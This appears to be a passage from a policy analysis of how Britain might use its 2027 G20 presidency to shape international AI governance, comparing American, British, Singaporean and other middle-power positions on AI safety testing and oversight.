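G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles formally in Miami, just before Britain's presidency begins. The principles discourage new AI regulators, and delegations that dislike a British proposal will be able to quote them against it.

The United States got its text adopted although its testing centre has a much smaller budget than AISI. The comparison is a little unfair to Britain, because the United States has far more power and was asking governments to do less. But it shows that the country holding the G20 presidency can get an AI text adopted without having the best testers.

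At the same meeting, ministers also launched the G20's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which deals with productivity, industry and jobs. Its voluntary objectives include apprenticeships in AI and sharing information about training. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, wanted a compact with broader principles before Burnham did. He called for a "global compact on AI" at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, as Bhaumik reported in the Deccan Herald. India may therefore question why it should work from a British draft, but British officials could also use Modi's earlier call as a reason to ask India to co-sponsor the text.

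Trump has been blunter than his diplomats, telling the United Nations in September that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", according to Fladgate. He had also written on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported. The office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, reportedly asked companies to keep new models from AISI. In October he told a conference in Singapore that cybersecurity could not be handed to international institutions or global governance frameworks, according to the Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

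The Americans have some advantage in any argument about wording, because they only have to keep out the sentences that British negotiators want to add. The United States hosts most of the leading developers, so it has less to gain from international oversight, and a G20 statement that leaves out AI governance would suit it well, as The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* points out.

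There is some room for a deal, though. The Carolina Principles encourage governments and companies to work together on vetting new technologies, which AISI already does without being a regulator. Its lack of legal powers worries MPs, but could help British diplomats present it as a model that fits the American text. American officials have also accepted technical guidance through the International Network, and might accept common test methods at the G20 too, so long as no international body could use the results to stop an American company from releasing a model.

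### What the presidency gives Britain without AISI

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 by rotation. It will choose the priorities, convene the sherpas, set up working groups and circulate drafts, and it can invite guests from outside the G20. France or Indonesia would have the same powers as president. Gordon Brown used them in 2009 to win support for tougher financial regulation, and an existing committee of central bankers and supervisors then did much of the detailed work on banking rules.

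Countries holding the G20 presidency usually get their favourite subjects into the group's AI texts. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that each presidency had added something. For example, Argentina added education, Italy labour rights and Indonesia tourism. None of them needed to lead the world in testing AI to do this. So if the Manchester Compact contains a promise to keep humans in control, the presidency alone could explain it. AISI's influence would be easier to see in details such as a definition of an internal release or a list of what a test report must contain.

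When Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019, it presented AI principles taken from the OECD. Most of the G20's national members had already accepted them there, so many delegations knew the text. Britain could try the same with the International Network's guidance, but this would be harder because the network has fewer members and neither China nor India has helped to write the guidance.

A G20 president can go ahead without one of the members. In November 2025 South Africa got a leaders' declaration with passages on AI adopted in Johannesburg, although the United States had stayed away and declined to join it, according to Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Burnham could do the same if Trump refused to negotiate, but it would be much harder if American officials came to Manchester and objected. Either way, the compact would not include the United States,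 whose companies it most needed to cover.

The countries behind the Norwegian and Finnish call have begun to build the means to coordinate on AI. Chatham House argues that Britain could drive that work among the middle powers while taking a leading role on AI security. Solomon had made a similar case for coalitions in a speech at Chatham House. Such a group would value AISI more than the United States does, because most of its members could not test the newest models without help. The presidency would give Britain a year to bring them together.

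The middle powers have proposals of their own, however. Singapore, which can also test AI models, did not wait for a British draft. Its foreign minister suggested a United Nations framework convention on AI safety in September, the same month that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a framework for managing AI risks. When Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, urged every country to build basic capacity for AI safety, he cited Singapore's institute as the model and mentioned Britain afterwards, though he was speaking in Singapore and may have named it first out of politeness.

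British hosts have had more success with companies. On 4 December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible AI that grew out of a meeting King Charles had held in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Negotiations took about two months. Britain's ability to bring American companies together is valuable, and in this case it depended on the King and the foundation.

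Burnham could use his invitations to Manchester in the same way. Inviting Norway, Finland and Singapore as guests would give supporters of the rival proposals a reason to pursue those proposals through the G20. They would also expect a share in the drafting. South Korea, which belongs to the International Network, is due to take over the G20 presidency in 2028, and its officials will then decide how much of the British text to carry forward.
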